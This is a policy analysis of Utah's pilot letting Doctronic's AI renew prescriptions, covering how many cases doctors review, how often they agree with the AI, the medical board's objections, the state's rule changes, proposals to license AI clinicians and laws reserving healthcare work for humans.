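Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in phase two, fewer than the contract describes. Fewer reviews make rare errors harder to rule out. If reviewers find no dangerous renewals among n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, at 95% confidence. Assuming one renewal per patient, phases one and two as the contract describes them give 1,250 reviews, so finding no dangerous renewals would rule out a rate above about 1 in 400. With a 10% sample in phase two, there would be 350 reviews,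 and the limit would be about 1 in 120.

### Is a renewal clerical work?

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic calls renewals "repetitive administrative tasks" and promises to free doctors for more complex cases. This is a clear example of the hopeful view that AI will let doctors work at the top of their licence. Renewals are a good test of that view because they are tedious, frequent and usually approved.

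Doctors' organisations reply that a renewal is also a chance to check on the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every refill calls for a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who refill without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, adds that a refill request may be when someone notices that a condition is getting worse. A patient whose kidneys are failing may feel well and answer every question honestly. The dispensing record shows only that the patient has been collecting the tablets, and the kidney result is in a health record that the software may not be able to access.

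The state's best reply is that many doctors don't review renewals closely either. The office's memorandum describes practices in which a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests, paying little attention to recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met. The office concedes that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited, so neither side can say how often a review changes the treatment.

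TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% to a doctor, who thought this was right in 69% of those cases and overcautious in the rest. The table shows these percentages as numbers of requests.

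| Out of 100 renewal requests | Doctor saw no problem | Doctor wanted more than a simple renewal |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 9 | 19 |

On these figures, doctors thought that about a quarter of requests needed something more, such as a new laboratory test. That is a lot for a task that both the company and the state describe as routine. The share of treatments that would have changed may be smaller, because a test may come back normal. Still, the figures support the licensing board more than the state's summary of high agreement suggests. They also support Doctronic on one point, since the AI picked out 19 of those 25 cases by itself.

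The other six are harder to judge. Fierce Healthcare explains that a second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and usually disagreed with the first. In 97% of the AI's recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This method favours the AI, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, and might have questioned some that the first had passed. Utah officials make a fairer comparison in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, where they report that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other.

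Agreement with the AI is also weak evidence that anyone would notice a change in the patient. The reviewers judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could not catch anything it had failed to collect. They worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and doctors who are shown a recommendation may defer to it (automation bias). The American College of Physicians says that, in general, such agreement rates do not by themselves establish safety. The state has since begun an independent review.

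The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious harm about three months after the launch, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Based on the company's own analyses, the office rated the risk in cases where doctor and software disagreed as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the office thinks ordinary users are unlikely to encounter them.

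### Who gets the time

While doctors check every renewal, the pilot saves them little or no work. In phase three it could save them a good deal. If the AI kept passing 28 of every 100 requests to doctors, they would see those and a sample of four to seven others, so about two-thirds of requests would never reach a doctor. Doctors' remaining work would be harder on average, which makes a job more expert in Autor and Thompson's model.

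However, Doctronic's doctors would do that work. The patient's own doctor would get fewer requests but would also know less about the patient. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), primary care doctors get no alert when the AI renews a prescription. This is a different loss from deskilling. A doctor with 20 years' practice will not forget how to adjust a blood pressure drug by handling fewer refills, but may not find out that a patient has stopped coming in.

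Practices can also save this time without AI. Doctronic's proposal cites an American Medical Association article by Garvey on how doctors can save two hours a day by renewing long-term prescriptions once a year. A practice that did this would keep the annual review and drop most of the repeat requests.

Nobody has measured whether any Utah doctor has used time saved by Doctronic for harder cases. The office plans to measure most benefits only in later phases. The feedback it has received so far, such as praise for round-the-clock service and support in several languages, comes mainly from the patient's side.

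### The board's objection and the state's changes

The medical board learned of the programme only after it was live. In April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every decision. It also told the members that such letters may come only out of public meetings, and reminded them that the board's role is advisory. The refusal directly illustrates Freidson's observation that doctors owe their autonomy to the state.

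The board had more influence than the refusal suggests. In May the office proposed several changes, most of which put clinicians back into the process:

- Doctronic should encourage patients to share their health record or have a free video visit, and should record why they decline.
- Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, should come off the list.
- Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or on the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, should answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a doctor at about 90 days and have a doctor's review twice a year after that.
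- The diuretic chlorthalidone should require a recent blood test and a visit at 90 days.

The office considered requiring access to the health record but decided against it, because many patients have no regular doctor whose records the company could fetch. It argued that the list already left out the drugs for which a record matters most. That argument is hard to reconcile with the office's new rules for blood thinners, which had been on the list from the start.

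The liability terms also needed fixing. The contract leaves injured patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy who now sits on the state's advisory group, had found the contract unclear about the company's accountability. The state's slides list clearer terms, better access to records and the removal of one drug among the improvements to the pilot.

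Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a product wins approval for a narrow use and then expands with less scrutiny. The programme has grown, though through new agreements. A pilot with the company Legion Health covers psychiatric medicines. In October 2026 the state added three more pilots, for acne treatment, refills and pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne pilot involves first prescriptions, which Doctronic's contract forbids. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reports that these tools could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) names University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health among the partners, so large health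 systems are now taking part as well as startups. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

### Giving software a licence

A waiver is temporary and covers one company, but some people want a permanent way to license AI to practise. According to TechTarget, Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI tools increasingly work like clinicians and so need a common standard of readiness. The Pennsylvania proposal borrows from the way doctors qualify. An AI would have to pass examinations, get a licence for a defined scope of practice and obtain privileges (local permission to work) from each hospital or clinic. A regulator could revoke the licence.

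Examinations are the least convincing of the four parts, because AI already does well on written cases, and these don't test how well it gathers the facts, which is the point in dispute over renewals. Local privileges look much more useful. Epic's sepsis model ranked patients considerably better at MetroHealth than at the University of Michigan, and a national licence would not reveal that difference.

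A defined scope resembles Doctronic's drug list, and would at least force a company to ask before widening that scope. Regulators may hesitate to revoke a widely used AI's licence because doing so would disrupt every dependent clinic at once, whereas revoking a doctor's licence leaves one practice to find cover. A licence would also have to name a version of the software and lapse when the company altered it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and the tuned system would not be the one that had passed the examination.

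The Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, has written a model AI Clinical Services Act for states that want to license AI. In Congress, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in January 2025 that would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it. Utah officials are considering several long-term approaches. One follows the stages of a doctor's career, with federal evaluation of the AI's training, a state-monitored "digital residency" and then ordinary discipline by the licensing division. Another keeps the AI under a doctor's supervision permanently, and a third relies on evidence from clinical trials.

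### Access as the reply

Supporters of these plans say that the objectors compare AI with a careful doctor, although many patients have no doctor at all. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal, and 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, according to the office's memorandum. The Utah Department of Commerce says that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients do not take their medicines as prescribed.

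The shortage is real, but renewals address only part of it. Doctronic can renew only what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, and patients must still see a clinician at intervals. This helps people who have lost their doctor or can't get an appointment in time, but does little for those who never had one. The figure for deaths is even less informative about the pilot. Matt Pavelle, the company's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting prescriptions, and that share includes patients who can't afford the drug.

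The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues more convincingly that a supervised trial settles responsibility in advance and produces data that a ban would not. Without an agreement, a pharmacist who filled an AI's renewal could be breaking scope-of-practice rules. This is a good case for running pilots, but a weaker one for how Utah started its own, since the board could have reviewed the drug list before the launch instead of four months later.

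### Laws that keep work for humans

Other laws go the opposite way. They reserve a decision, a service or a title to people.

| What the law reserves | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing insurance cover on medical grounds | California, Indiana, Utah | California's law took effect in January 2025, Indiana's passed in 2026 and Utah's applies from January 2027 |
| Therapy | Illinois | In force since August 2025 |
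| The title of nurse | Oregon | Passed in 2025 |

Illinois bans offering therapy through AI but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work such as scheduling and notes, which is roughly the division of labour recommended in the hopeful account. Oregon's law stops a company from calling its software a registered nurse. This protects patients from being misled about who is looking after them, but a hospital could still give the software a nurse's tasks under another name.

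Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions but will soon require a human to make any decision to refuse payment for a drug. Both policies let software approve requests but require a person to handle those that might be refused. This is a sensible safeguard for insurance, where a mistaken approval costs only money. It gives much less protection when software is prescribing, because mistakenly renewing a blood thinner can cause a bleed.

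### The older quarrel over who may prescribe

Doctors have made similar objections to letting other health workers prescribe. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training in diagnosis and treatment, may prescribe independently in some American states but need a doctor's collaboration in others. Medical associations argue that nurse practitioners' shorter training endangers patients. Nurses' organisations point to doctor shortages, access to care in rural areas, and studies of patient outcomes. In recent years Utah has given wider prescribing powers to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists.

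The evidence on safety is mixed. The Cochrane review of hospital care found that nurses can safely do much of what doctors do. *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), by the economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen, found that nurse practitioners in emergency departments for American veterans on average used more resources and had worse outcomes than doctors. But performance varied so much within each profession that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would outperform a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time.

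Licensing rules also affect what clinicians earn. Morris Kleiner and colleagues, in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), found that where only doctors could prescribe controlled drugs, doctors earned more and nurse practitioners less. Stricter rules also raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16%, with no sign of improvement in infant mortality or malpractice premiums. A profession that profits from a rule can still be right about safety, so the finding is a reason to ask for data but not to dismiss the objection.

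Doctors' income explains less of the fight over renewals. American doctors often earn nothing for approving a refill from their inbox, though they do earn from the visit if they refuse and the patient has to come in. Doctronic has a clearer financial interest. It sells $39 video consultations alongside its free chatbot, and it told the state that its AI could eventually handle a significant share of routine care.

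Pharmacists are in an odd position, because they have long used the argument about access to care against doctors and can now use it against the software. The difference between what Utah allows pharmacists to do and what it allows the software to do reflects poorly on the state.

| | Pharmacist, emergency refill | Doctronic's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 30 days, or the amount last dispensed | 30, 60 or 90 days |
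| Information | The pharmacy's own records and the patient in person | A photograph, dispensing records and the patient's answers |
| Doctor's approval | None | Before the renewal, later only for a sample |

The pharmacy magazine Drug Topics (2026) argues that pharmacists should have at least as much authority to renew prescriptions as the AI. It notes that a pharmacist, unlike Doctronic, can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. This proposal would relieve doctors of the work and still give a professional whom patients already visit the chance to notice a problem. But busy pharmacists would need time to do it, and Doctronic's proposal lists their workload as one of the problems it is meant to solve.

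Utah is also running a 12-month test of whether dental hygienists can use an AI tool to make certain diagnoses from X-rays without involving a dentist (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The software widens the scope of practice of a licensed person who is in the room with the patient. Dentists have the same reasons to object that doctors had with nurse practitioners, but the hygienist can look in the patient's mouth when the software's reading doesn't match the X-ray.
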